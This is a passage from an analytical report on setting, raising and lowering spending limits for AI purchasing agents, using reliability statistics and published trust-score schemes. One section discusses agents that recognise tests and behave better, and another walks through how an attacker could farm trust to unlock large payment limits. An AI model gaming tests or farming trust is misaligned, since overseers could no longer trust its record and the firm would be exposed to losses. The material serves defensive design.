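Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as aircraft controls, which were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An assessor with no other knowledge would have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion. If the target is a million hours and the assessor can test for only a thousand, a clean test adds so little evidence that the assessor must more or less believe the software will meet the target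 before testing starts.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up early and those that remain are rare and slow to find. In data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures, and testing up to that point had taken 22 times as long. After 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 units, and testing had taken about 70 times as long as that. One study of IBM software found that about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of use.

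In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their main point still held, but denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate very long tests, which shifts the doubt to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted.

A purchasing agent doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as an aircraft, but the firm has the same problem on a smaller scale if it wants to show a 0.1% fault rate and can't wait 75 weeks.

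#### Using what the firm already believes

The rule of three leaves out everything the firm knew before the first purchase, such as test results or other customers' experience. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible fault rate, which hardly anyone can justify. The firm might reasonably say it is 90% confident that the fault rate is 0.1% or lower, but have no view about how the remaining 10% is spread.

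*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which works with a partial belief like this. Among all the priors that fit the belief, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the result.

Suppose the firm wants to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. A theorem by Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, gives the least favourable prior. It puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%. The calculation then goes like this:

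1. The odds in favour of the good agent start at 9 to 1.
2. A good agent gets a purchase right 99.9% of the time and a bad one 99%, so each clean purchase multiplies the odds by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009.
3. After 83 clean purchases, the odds have slightly more than doubled, to 19 to 1, which is 95%.

The result depends heavily on where the firm starts:

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is 0.1% or lower | Clean purchases needed | Weeks |
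|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 326 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 569 | 14.2 |

The firm would need about 300 under the rule of three. The comparison is only rough, because "confidence" has a different meaning in each method. In the rule of three, it reflects how unlikely the record would be if the agent were bad, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that the agent is good.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. In a standard analysis, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than people would need 69 million such miles, while one who was only 10% confident would need 476 million.

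The method's obvious weakness is that its result depends heavily on the starting confidence. A firm that began at 95% would need no clean purchases. The method also can't support a claim below the 0.1% in the original belief, however long the record is.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest a way to avoid overstating the starting figure. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). A vendor whose agent had met the 0.1% target at eight similar firms could therefore justify a starting figure of 90%. But each firm would have needed about 3,000 clean purchases to know that the agent had met the target, and few vendors could produce such records today.

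### Records from other deployments

A firm that relies on another customer's record with an agent faces two uncertainties, according to Littlewood and Strigini. The record is only a sample of the agent's behavior there, and the new deployment may not belong to the same population. More purchases reduce the sampling error but not the uncertainty about how the two firms differ. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

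*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a compromise between counting an old record in full and discarding it. In its example, a self-driving car has driven in a city without failure in winter and now has to drive there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the paper's conservative assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios, such as short stretches of traffic, count as about 120 summer ones.

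Adding to the old record also helps less and less. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor's confidence that the car meets the target is 84.4% without any winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. More winter driving would barely raise that confidence, because the assessor would still be unsure whether winter and summer are comparable.

The ratio of roughly eight to one comes from the numbers in that example, so a firm can't apply it to purchases. But the same reasoning suggests that the millionth purchase a vendor's agent makes elsewhere adds almost nothing to a new customer's evidence, while the first hundred in the customer's own office add a great deal. The method assumes that the car's software stays the same, so it doesn't cover an agent whose model has changed.

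### After a change of model, prompt or tools

Vendors can change an agent much faster than a firm can test it. If a vendor replaces the model every month, the firm collects at most about 170 purchases with any one version. Even if none of them has a fault, the firm can't rule out a fault rate of up to about 1.7% from that version's record alone.

In Shajari's terms, the old agent's log is still valid after such a change but may no longer apply. He tested software based on this distinction with a simulated trading agent. When he replaced the agent's model, the software reduced what the agent could do, because the evidence concerned the old model. In another test, the agent stayed the same but the market entered conditions that the evidence didn't cover. The software cut the largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000 and allowed the agent only to propose trades. It restored the agent's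 authority when the market returned to normal. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect, as intended.

Under a more permissive policy, the same evidence and market change led to a $5,000 limit, and the agent could continue live trading. So even if everyone agrees on which evidence still applies, somebody has to decide how much risk to accept.

These tests show that the software follows its rules. Shajari told the software about each change and had specified beforehand which evidence depended on what, so the tests don't show whether it would notice an unannounced update. They also didn't measure whether the new model traded worse or whether the reduced limits prevented losses. Shajari, who has applied for patents on related methods, lists most of these gaps.

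#### What the firm can keep

A change to the prompt can matter as much as a new model. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points when only the prompt's formatting changed. Current models may be less sensitive, but a firm that rewrites its agent's instructions shouldn't assume that the old fault rate still holds. Zhao also includes changes to the information the agent retrieves, its filters, and how a provider routes requests between models among the changes that can matter.

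Some of the record stays valid after any of these changes. The firm still knows how often suppliers ask for a second payment, what its usual quantities and prices are, and how much it gets back on returns. It has to relearn only how the agent reacts.

An organization can quickly learn something about a new agent by giving it the last 300 requests from the log without letting it pay. If the agent proposes sensible orders for all of them, it probably reads requests correctly. This replay misses payment faults, as does a trial in which people do the buying, so it can't replace a period of real purchases.

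Fixing the cause of a duplicate order is also a change. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts a result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a fix, it can be more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the fix made no difference, than to start counting again from zero.

In the running example, the firm needs about 470 purchases with one fault to support the 1% figure. If the fault came at purchase 50, keeping the count requires about 420 more clean purchases, while starting over requires 300. If it came at purchase 250, keeping the count requires only about 220 more, so starting over is stricter. A careful firm can require whichever is longer, especially since a bad fix can introduce a new fault.

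### When the agent recognises a test

A further problem with test results is that some recent models can recognise a test and then behave differently. Shajari points out that evidence can be authentic, up to date and from the right conditions, and still make such an agent look better than it is, and his software doesn't check for this.

Suppose an agent passes 300 test purchases but recognises 80% of them as tests. If the firm assumes the worst, it counts only the other 60, where the agent thought the purchase was real, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate instead of 1%. But the firm rarely knows what share of the tests the agent recognised.

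Test purchases should therefore look like ordinary ones, with real suppliers, normal amounts, and the untidy wording that colleagues use. An agent can easily tell that a request from "Test User 1" for 400 staplers is a test. The firm can also mix a few test requests into a normal week and compare the agent's choices with those it makes on similar real orders. A clear difference would be a warning, though finding none in a small sample wouldn't prove much.

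Real purchases with small limits are also better evidence than simulated ones because, as Shajari notes, success in simulated trading is little evidence of how an agent will handle partly filled orders, a failed provider, or irreversible losses.

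## Raising, lowering and resetting limits

Once a firm knows how much an agent's record proves, it has to use that record to set new limits. Three published schemes describe in detail how an agent gains and loses authority, but none bases its numbers on how much money the firm could lose.

### AWS's trust score

The score that AWS computes from an agent's last 50 actions determines its tier:

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
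|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Also execute and modify, with the system flagging anomalies |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

Promotion is slow because an agent's score has to stay above the promotion threshold for a whole window of 50 actions. That threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier, so an agent needs 76 to become trusted but then keeps that tier until its score drops back to 71. Without this margin, an agent that hovers around 71 could gain and lose permissions every few actions. As a result, two agents with a score of 73 can have different permissions, depending on which tier each was in before.

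Safety makes up only 20% of the score. An agent with 80 for safety and 100 for everything else would score 96, enough for the top tier. AWS therefore adds a separate safety floor, whose value the firm chooses. If the agent's safety measure falls below the floor, or the system detects hidden instructions from an attacker, the agent drops a tier at once, whatever its total score. The share of proposals that people reject also caps the safety measure, so a 30% rejection rate limits it to 70, but this cap has no effect if the reviewer approves everything.

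Fifty actions are too few to justify the freedom an agent earns from them. Even 50 actions without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%. AWS also counts every use of a tool as an action, so if a purchasing agent runs 20 searches for each order, the 50 actions include only two or three orders. The top tier gives full access with no spending cap.

### Corrections and a person's authorisation

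In the Digital Apprentice framework, Weber and Taneja track each skill separately, so an agent could order paper alone while a person still approves its travel bookings. The agent moves from observing to drafting, then to work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally to independent work. Each promotion after the first requires:

- a lower correction rate than three review windows earlier
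- a correction rate no higher than a fixed threshold
- enough outputs that pass an automated quality check, if the firm has a reliable one
- a person's recorded authorisation

An agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate rises too high or it receives requests too unlike earlier ones. To regain its previous level, it has to meet all the conditions again.

Requiring authorisation makes somebody look at the record before the agent gets more freedom. Under a literal reading of the first condition, an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never be promoted, because it can't improve on its count of zero from three windows ago. A firm could drop the condition once corrections are rare.

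More corrections don't always mean the agent has become worse. Weber and Taneja also consider cases where the professional's methods or the evaluation criteria have changed. If a firm switches to another brand of chair and nobody tells the agent, people will correct its chair orders until someone updates the instructions, and demoting the agent wouldn't help.

A drop in corrections can also be misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against promoting an agent when people approve more of its work unchanged but later undo more of it. For a purchasing agent, the firm should check whether returns rise as corrections fall.

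The framework leaves the firm to set its thresholds, and the pilot tested the quality of written output, not the promotion rule. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, derive the required number of clean approvals from the operator's tolerance for risk. They calculate that ten clean approvals in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%, and that operators' own policies would require 3 to 15 times as many. They acknowledge that ten is still the default in their own software. In that software, 13 of 33 kinds of action, including deleting a code repository, never become automatic, however good the record.

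### From $10 to $50,000 a payment

Sharif (2026), in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions*, proposes dollar limits for each trust level. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is a proposal from one company, CyberSecAI, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The August 2026 version sets these limits:

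| Level | Score | Per payment | Per day | Minimum wait at the level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | – |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | None |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 7 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 14 days |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 30 days |

Five measures each contribute up to 20 points: verified code, successful payments, consistent behaviour, time in operation and a lack of anomalies. Each successful payment adds a bonus of half a point, up to a total of 30. An attempt to exceed the limit deducts two points, and an anomaly deducts five.

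These points would work badly for the purchasing agent in the running example. At L2, it would gain 15 points a week for its 30 small purchases and lose 20 when the system refused its eight chair orders and two laptop orders. Its normal work would therefore lose it five points a week. A confirmation step would avoid this, but the draft rejects payments above the limit outright.

The steps between levels are also large. To let the agent buy $1,500 laptops, the firm would have to move it from L3 to L4, which would also allow $50,000 payments.

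The August version has the same limits and waits as Sharif's March version. In *ATTP* (2026), a broader draft from June, Sharif kept the dollar limits but made promotion harder. An agent needs at least 128 days and 625 successful actions to reach the top level, and its principal has to vouch for it before the last promotion. New limits take effect 24 hours after a promotion. Sharif wrote that the June draft replaced the March version, but the August version returned to the shorter waits. Anyone adopting the draft should check which version they have.

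### Holding the plausible loss constant

Sharif lists the most an attacker could take per day at each level, but these figures repeat the daily limits. They don't justify letting an agent with a given record lose $200,000 rather than $2,000.

Suppose an agent has made 60 successful payments, enough for the full bonus. By the rule of three, up to 5% of its payments could still fail. If the firm loses 80% of the value of a failed payment, the plausible loss is $2 a day at L1 and $8,000 a day at L4. The evidence at L4 can be the same as at L1, apart from the time that has passed.

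A firm could instead keep the plausible loss constant and let the limit rise only as the evidence improves:

limit per purchase = acceptable weekly loss / (purchases a week × highest plausible failure rate × share lost)

For 40 purchases a week, an acceptable loss of $100 a week and 80% of the value lost, the limits are:

| Clean purchases | Failure rate is probably below | Constant-loss limit | Confirmation threshold if the reviewer catches half |
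|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | $62 | $100 |
| 300 | 1% | $312 | $500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $3,125 | $5,000 |

In this example, each clean purchase raises the limit by about $1. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar approach for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. Staged deployment limits the early risk while evidence of safe driving accumulates.

The last column gives the confirmation threshold, calculated from the confirmation formula. Where it differs from the constant-loss limit, the firm should use the lower of the two. If the constant-loss limit is lower, the firm pays for some reviews that cost more than they save, but its plausible loss is smaller. If the confirmation threshold is lower, the extra reviews save money, even though the firm could afford the loss. With these figures, the constant-loss limit is lower unless the reviewer catches more than 80% of bad purchases.

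The $100 is the average loss at the highest plausible failure rate if every purchase costs as much as the limit allows. Some weeks could be worse, but the average would usually be lower because most of the agent's purchases cost only $40.

A limit based on average losses can still allow a large single loss. At a limit of $3,125, a purchase that loses 80% of its value would cost the firm $2,500, or two and a half times its quarterly loss budget of $1,000. The firm should therefore also cap the limit for unconfirmed purchases at $1,250, so that a single loss of this kind stays within the budget.

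The rule doesn't cover purchases that a person confirms, either. In the first weeks, the chairs and laptops come to $4,600 a week. If 5% are bad and the reviewer catches half of those, the firm would lose another $92 a week on average.

### Large purchases need their own record

After 36 weeks, the agent would have made 1,440 purchases. If all were clean, the formula would let it spend $1,500 without confirmation, even though only 72 of them were laptops. The firm should apply the formula to each kind of purchase separately and add up the results.

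For each kind, the plausible weekly loss is roughly

3 × price × share lost / weeks of clean purchases

The number of purchases a week cancels out, because an agent that buys something more often puts more money at risk but also provides evidence faster. In the running example, the plausible weekly losses are:

| Purchase | After 6 clean weeks | After 12 | After 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $16 | $8 | $2 |
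| $200 | $80 | $40 | $11 |
| $1,500 | $600 | $300 | $86 |
| All | $696 | $348 | $99 |

The plausible losses from small and medium purchases together fall below $100 a week after six weeks. With laptops included, this takes 42 weeks. If the firm notices only half of the agent's faults, the plausible losses double, and it has to wait 12 weeks without laptops or 84 weeks with them.

Some purchases are so rare that the agent will never collect enough evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point about rare, costly failures. A firm that buys one delivery van every two years should have a person confirm each purchase.

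### How an attacker could farm trust

Under Sharif's August draft, the bonus depends on the number of successful payments, not their size. Sixty payments of 10 cents cost $6 and earn all 30 points. The draft flags an agent that makes more than ten payments in a minute, so an attacker would need about six minutes to earn the full bonus without being flagged. The top level requires another 50 points from the five measures, but an attacker with verified code and an orderly record could get those too.

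After that, the attacker only has to wait. The three waiting periods total 51 days, after which the daily limit is $200,000, 4,000 times the $50 limit at L1.

Sharif describes this attack and offers several defences besides the waits. The system flags any payment more than five times the agent's average. Payments between agents of the same developer earn no bonus, and all of a developer's agents share a daily limit. The top level also has a finite limit and extra audits.

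These defences would slow an attacker, but they leave gaps. An agent loses five points for an unusually large payment, but the draft doesn't require the system to block it. Blocking is mandatory only when an agent makes three or more payments above 85% of its per-payment limit within an hour. Five payments of $40,000 would use up the daily limit without meeting that condition. An agent with a score of 100 can lose 20 points and still be at the top level, so most of the money might be gone before the system demoted it. The attacker could also make the early payments to a shop registered under another name and get the $6 back.

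Sharif acknowledges that a patient attacker can reach the top level by behaving well for 60 days or more, but suggests that running a legitimate operation for that long may cost more than the fraud brings in. If $200,000 is available on the first day, the operation would have to cost more than $3,900 a day for 51 days to make the fraud unprofitable, and software that makes a few small purchases costs far less.

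The June draft sets stricter conditions, but making 625 payments of 10 cents still costs only $62.50, and the principal who has to vouch for the agent could be the attacker.

#### Possible repairs

Credit toward a higher limit should depend on the size of the payments in an agent's record. Suppose an agent had to complete 60 payments, each at least a fifth of its new limit, before each promotion. To get a $50,000 limit, it would have to make $600,000 of purchases. An attacker who paid a shop they controlled, and lost 3% in card fees, would spend $18,000. That is much more than $6 but much less than $200,000, so checking amounts alone isn't enough when the attacker can choose the seller.

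A deposit from the vendor would make the attack less profitable. To remove all the profit, the deposit would have to equal what the agent could take before someone stopped it. For an agent with a $200,000 daily limit whose owner checks once a day, that is $200,000. At 8% interest, this deposit would cost an honest vendor $16,000 a year. With a $5,000 daily limit, the deposit would cost only $400 a year, so vendors would have a reason not to ask for more authority than their customers need.

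The deposit has to come from the people behind the agent, since a promised reward may not influence the agent itself. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two models on 60 tasks and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on their success.

A limit on the combined spending of each owner's agents also helps. Sharif's draft requires one but doesn't set an amount. Without it, someone with 100 agents at the top level could spend $20 million a day. Since new names are easy to create, the limit should apply to a verified company or person and not just to an account.

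The simplest fix is to stop raising the limit once it covers the agent's work. An agent that spends $5,800 in a normal week doesn't need a $200,000 daily limit. A lower limit also protects against an attacker who steals an established agent's credentials and so doesn't need to farm trust.

A firm that runs its own purchasing agent has less to fear from trust farming than a marketplace that accepts agents from strangers, because the firm's agent is more likely to be faulty than dishonest.

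### When to lower a limit

All three schemes let an agent lose authority faster than it gains it. In the running example, if the firm sends the chairs back to a reviewer for no good reason, the eight extra requests cost only $16 a week.

A firm must choose carefully what triggers the demotion. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested such a rule on 100 simulated histories. An agent moved up a level after three good readings in a row and moved down at once if its score (maximum 1) fell by more than 0.1 in one step.

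When the score collapsed suddenly, the rule cut the agent's authority immediately, two steps sooner than a rule that needed three readings to lower or raise authority. After the agent recovered, the first rule also began to restore authority in about 11 steps instead of 17.

When the same decline took 5 to 20 steps, the rule almost never responded, because no single drop was large enough. Agents had too much authority for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the decline period, compared with about 10 under the slower rule. The test used artificial scores and no real agents, but the weakness follows from the rule itself. For example, an agent whose error rate rises slowly from 1% to 5% over three months may never have a day bad enough to trigger the rule.

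Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger based on how low the score is, but they haven't tested this combination. AWS's scheme already has such a trigger, which removes an agent's tier when its score reaches the bottom of the range.

A lower limit should also apply to orders that the system has approved but not yet sent. Suppose the firm lowers the limit from $300 to $100 at 10 a.m., while a chair order approved at 9:55 is still in the queue. Shajari recommends that the system record which version of the agent's authority each approval relied on, and reject the order if that version is out of date. The agent can then request approval again under the new limit.

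### A schedule for the purchasing agent

The firm in the running example can now combine these rules. Suppose it accepts a plausible loss of $100 a week on unconfirmed purchases, loses 80% of the value of each bad one, and notices half of the agent's faults. A reasonable schedule has three tiers:

| Tier | Purchases without confirmation | Daily limit on unconfirmed spending | Condition for entry |
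|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | None | $0 | The agent is new |
| Small | Up to $100 | $330 | Four weeks with at most one bad small order |
| Medium | Up to $300 | $1,000 | Twelve weeks without a fault in small or medium orders |

The plausible loss on small purchases is about $76 a week with one bad order in the first four weeks, and just over $100 with two. After 12 clean weeks, the plausible loss on small and medium purchases together is about $96.

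The head of purchasing must also sign off on each promotion, after checking the number of returns and the results of planted test orders. For the medium tier, someone must also start checking purchases at weekends. A good record alone doesn't justify a higher daily limit, because an agent can go a year without mistakes and still get stuck in a retry loop.

#### Demotion

Every Monday, the firm recalculates the plausible loss from the last 12 weeks. If it exceeds $150 a week, the agent drops one tier. The gap between $100 for promotion and $150 for demotion has the same purpose as AWS's five-point margin. One bad chair order in 12 weeks raises the plausible loss to about $140, so the agent keeps its tier. A second raises it to about $180, so the agent drops a tier and a person has to confirm chair orders again.

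This catches a slow decline, but a sudden failure can't wait until Monday. The system should stop the agent immediately after:

- three bad or duplicate purchases in one day
- a payment to a seller that the firm hasn't approved
- an attempt to get around a refusal, for example by splitting an order

The agent returns to the trial tier once someone has found the cause. If the cause was a supplier's faulty website and the agent behaved correctly, the head of purchasing can restore its old tier.

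#### Resets

Zhao argues that a claim about reliability should name the changes that trigger a new assessment. The firm can list them in advance:

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| New model | The agent replays the last 300 requests without paying, then spends two clean weeks in the trial tier before it returns to the small tier. |
| New prompt or tools | The agent replays the same requests, and a person confirms its next 40 purchases. |
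| New supplier | A person confirms the first five orders from that supplier. |
| No purchases for 60 days | A person confirms the next 40 purchases. |
| New owner | The agent keeps its tier, and the owner reviews its permissions. |

A change of model resets the limits only partially. The firm keeps its quantity caps and supplier list, and the agent can return to the small tier after two weeks instead of four. Two clean weeks are just enough to bring the plausible loss on small purchases below $100. But the 12-week count for the medium tier starts again, because the old model's record can't replace evidence of how the new model behaves.

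If the vendor replaces the model every month, the agent will never reach the medium tier. The firm could ask the vendor to keep one version available for a year, or accept the $16 weekly cost of reviewing the chairs.

AWS retests an agent whenever someone changes its prompt, configuration or tools, and blocks the release if the agent takes even one unauthorised action in a simulated attack. A firm could add this test to the replay. The test might miss an unannounced update from the model's provider, but the planted cases that AWS mixes into live traffic could reveal a change in behaviour.

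Sharif's draft instead deducts 30 points after 90 days without activity and removes the penalty as soon as the agent resumes. An agent with 100 points falls to 70, which still allows it to spend $5,000 a day. Its first payment after the break restores the 30 points, but it is unclear from the draft whether the agent must wait 30 days to regain the top level. Prices and suppliers may have changed during the purchasing agent's break, so its first purchases afterwards are the ones to check.

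#### The ceiling

A person confirms every laptop order, however good the agent's record becomes. One bad $1,500 order would cost the firm $1,200, which is more than its loss budget for a quarter. Reviewing two orders a week costs only $4.

The $1,000 daily limit and the cap of two laptops per order also stay in place. Bank transfers always need confirmation, and the agent can never change its own limits or a supplier's bank details. In Shajari's framework, too, the principal sets a ceiling, and evidence can only raise or lower the agent's authority beneath it. To raise the ceiling, the firm's managers have to decide that they can afford to lose more.

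## Arguments for and against graduated permission

The purchasing agent's three tiers belong to a tradition that began with research on undersea robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how the work changes as the machine does more by itself. Engineers still use the ten levels of automation that grew out of that report. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action in time. At level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores people altogether.

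Most controls on a spending agent fit somewhere on this list. A confirmation request is level 5, a delayed purchase that anyone can cancel is level 6, and a purchase that someone sees in the log the next morning is roughly level 7.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A purchasing agent could collect and compare laptop quotes on its own but wait for approval before it pays.

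### Levels for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the agent's user. For a purchasing agent, they would look roughly like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The buyer plans and places orders, and the agent helps when asked. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both do part of the work, and the buyer can take over at any time. |
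| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but regularly asks for advice and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before an important step. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the buyer can only read the log or switch it off. |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult someone before each step. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can safely run all day without supervision. A spending cap mostly limits agency, while a confirmation threshold limits autonomy, so a firm can tighten one and relax the other.

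Under one proposal, an independent body would issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. A firm could learn from the certificate whether the agent asks for approval before it pays, but not how often its proposed payments are wrong.

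Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by testing it alone first, then giving it more and more help until it passes. But one agent could fail the first round because it makes mistakes, and another because it is waiting for an approval that never comes. Both might end up at the same level, though only the first is bad at the job.

#### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a system from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives each agent two ratings from 1 to 5, one for capability and one for permission. Reviewers use them as follows:

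1. They rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission it could receive.
2. They ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible damage, whether anyone can undo it, and who is accountable.
3. If it isn't, they consider a lower level.
4. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the application.

One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised (level 4), but it works at level 3, where a person approves important actions, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data. Another agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of level 3 but only gives advice, because installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to undo.

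Two ratings let the company change an agent's permission in either direction without reassessing its capability. They also make it harder to argue that an agent should have more freedom just because a new model scores better on a benchmark. But the two cases show only that a company can apply the system. Zheng and colleagues don't compare losses under this system with losses under another.

### A single level for many tasks

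In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes the task force's reasons and adds several more. One reason is that a machine on a mission performs many functions, often at the same time, and people may control some closely while leaving others to the computer.

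A single level would also be misleading for the purchasing agent. It may order cables alone while it waits for someone to approve a laptop, so it is close to Feng's level 5 for the cables and at level 4 for the laptop.

Bradshaw and colleagues also object that "autonomy" can mean either how much a machine can do without help or how free it is from outside control. NASA let its early Mars rovers do less on their own than they were capable of, because a failure would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they use "over-trust" for the opposite mistake of giving a machine more freedom than it can handle. A low first limit protects a firm from over-trust but may lead to under-reliance if the firm never raises it.

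A thermostat can do very little, but it needs no supervision in an ordinary house. This is a problem for ExxonMobil's system, whose table gives the simplest tools only the lowest level of permission. Zheng and colleagues write elsewhere that a less capable system can have more freedom if its scope is narrow, which seems the better rule. A script that reorders printer paper when the shelf is nearly empty doesn't need to reason or plan, and a firm can let it run alone with a monthly spending cap.

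A reasonable reply to the objection is to give each kind of task its own level, as the purchasing agent's schedule partly does. Tomašev and colleagues suggest something similar, replacing a single reputation score with a set of signed credentials, each for a particular skill. But separate levels make the system more complex, and a firm with 20 categories of purchase would have 20 levels to review after every change of model. ExxonMobil uses only five levels because lawyers and risk staff also have to apply them, and they might apply a more complicated system inconsistently or ignore it. A firm could start with separate levels for the few categories where mistakes are much more expensive or harder to undo.

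Research on automation doesn't settle which level is best for a given task. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should rely less on artificial experiments. An agent's level on paper may also differ from its level in practice. If an approver accepts every request without reading it, the agent is effectively at level 5.

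### Should every agent reach the top?

Graduated permission suggests that an agent ought to move up through the tiers. If the highest tier has a name like "Autonomous", a manager may see an agent that stays in a middle tier for years as a failure, even if it does exactly what the firm needs. Bradshaw and colleagues end their list of myths about autonomous systems with the belief that full autonomy is always desirable.

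Letting an agent act without human approval makes sense in some cases. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to control distant spacecraft without people because signals from Earth would arrive too late in an emergency. But Bradshaw and colleagues note that human experts played crucial roles in most of the hardest uses of such machines, including rovers, underwater vehicles and robots that inspect disaster sites. The spacecraft argument doesn't apply to an order for office chairs, which can wait an hour for an answer.

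Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Feng and colleagues cite this view and agree that the risks of level 5 on their own scale may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can add up over many steps when nobody intervenes. They see two possible exceptions: agents in a closed environment, such as a simulation, and tasks so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

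A firm can accept the argument against full autonomy and still use tiers, as long as the top tier has limits. For example, the purchasing agent would always need approval to buy a laptop. The argument is stronger against schemes like AWS's, in which the best agents get full access without a spending cap. It is also a reason to set the top limit before deploying the agent, because after a year of good results, each increase may look harmless and nobody may ask whether the agent needs it.

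### Permission for each task

A firm could give an agent permission for one task at a time instead of setting standing limits. Tomašev and colleagues propose a scheme in which an agent gets access for a high-stakes task only when the task requires it, and loses that access when the task ends. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, it can pass on only the permissions that part requires.

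Narrow permissions help most when an attacker steals the agent's credentials or tricks the agent into misusing them. If the agent has a standing limit of $330 a day, an attacker who gains access on Friday evening can spend $990 before Monday's check. Permission for a single $40 order limits the loss to $40.

A person or a program has to grant each permission, though. If a person reviews all 40 of the purchasing agent's weekly orders at $2 per review, the total is $80 a week, and reviewing the cable orders costs more than it saves. A program needs a rule for when to approve an order, and a rule such as "approve cables under $100 if this agent has a good record" is itself a permission tier.

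Tomašev and colleagues also keep standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. Less trusted agents face caps on transaction value and compulsory oversight. Very simple tasks skip the procedure, because negotiating and checking them would take more effort than they are worth. The scheme is a design, and they report no experiments, so how well the combination works has not been measured. Permission per task is clearly better than a tier for a firm's rare, expensive purchases, such as a delivery van every two years.

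### Graduated licences for teenage drivers

Good measurements of how permission tiers affect losses from AI agents are hard to find, but researchers have often studied a similar system for teenage drivers. In the United States, new drivers under 18 first drive with a supervisor. They may then drive alone, with limits on driving at night, carrying several young passengers, or both, before they get a full licence.

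In *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed the evidence on graduated licensing for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. They covered 34 studies, according to Public Health Law Research's *Graduated driver licensing laws*. In the five that gave adjusted rates of injury crashes per head of population, the median fall was 21% (range 2% to 46%). A rate per head can fall just because fewer teenagers drive, but crashes per licensed driver generally fell as well. Russell and colleagues conclude that graduated licensing works, that the size of the effect varies, and that stricter programmes appear to prevent more deaths.

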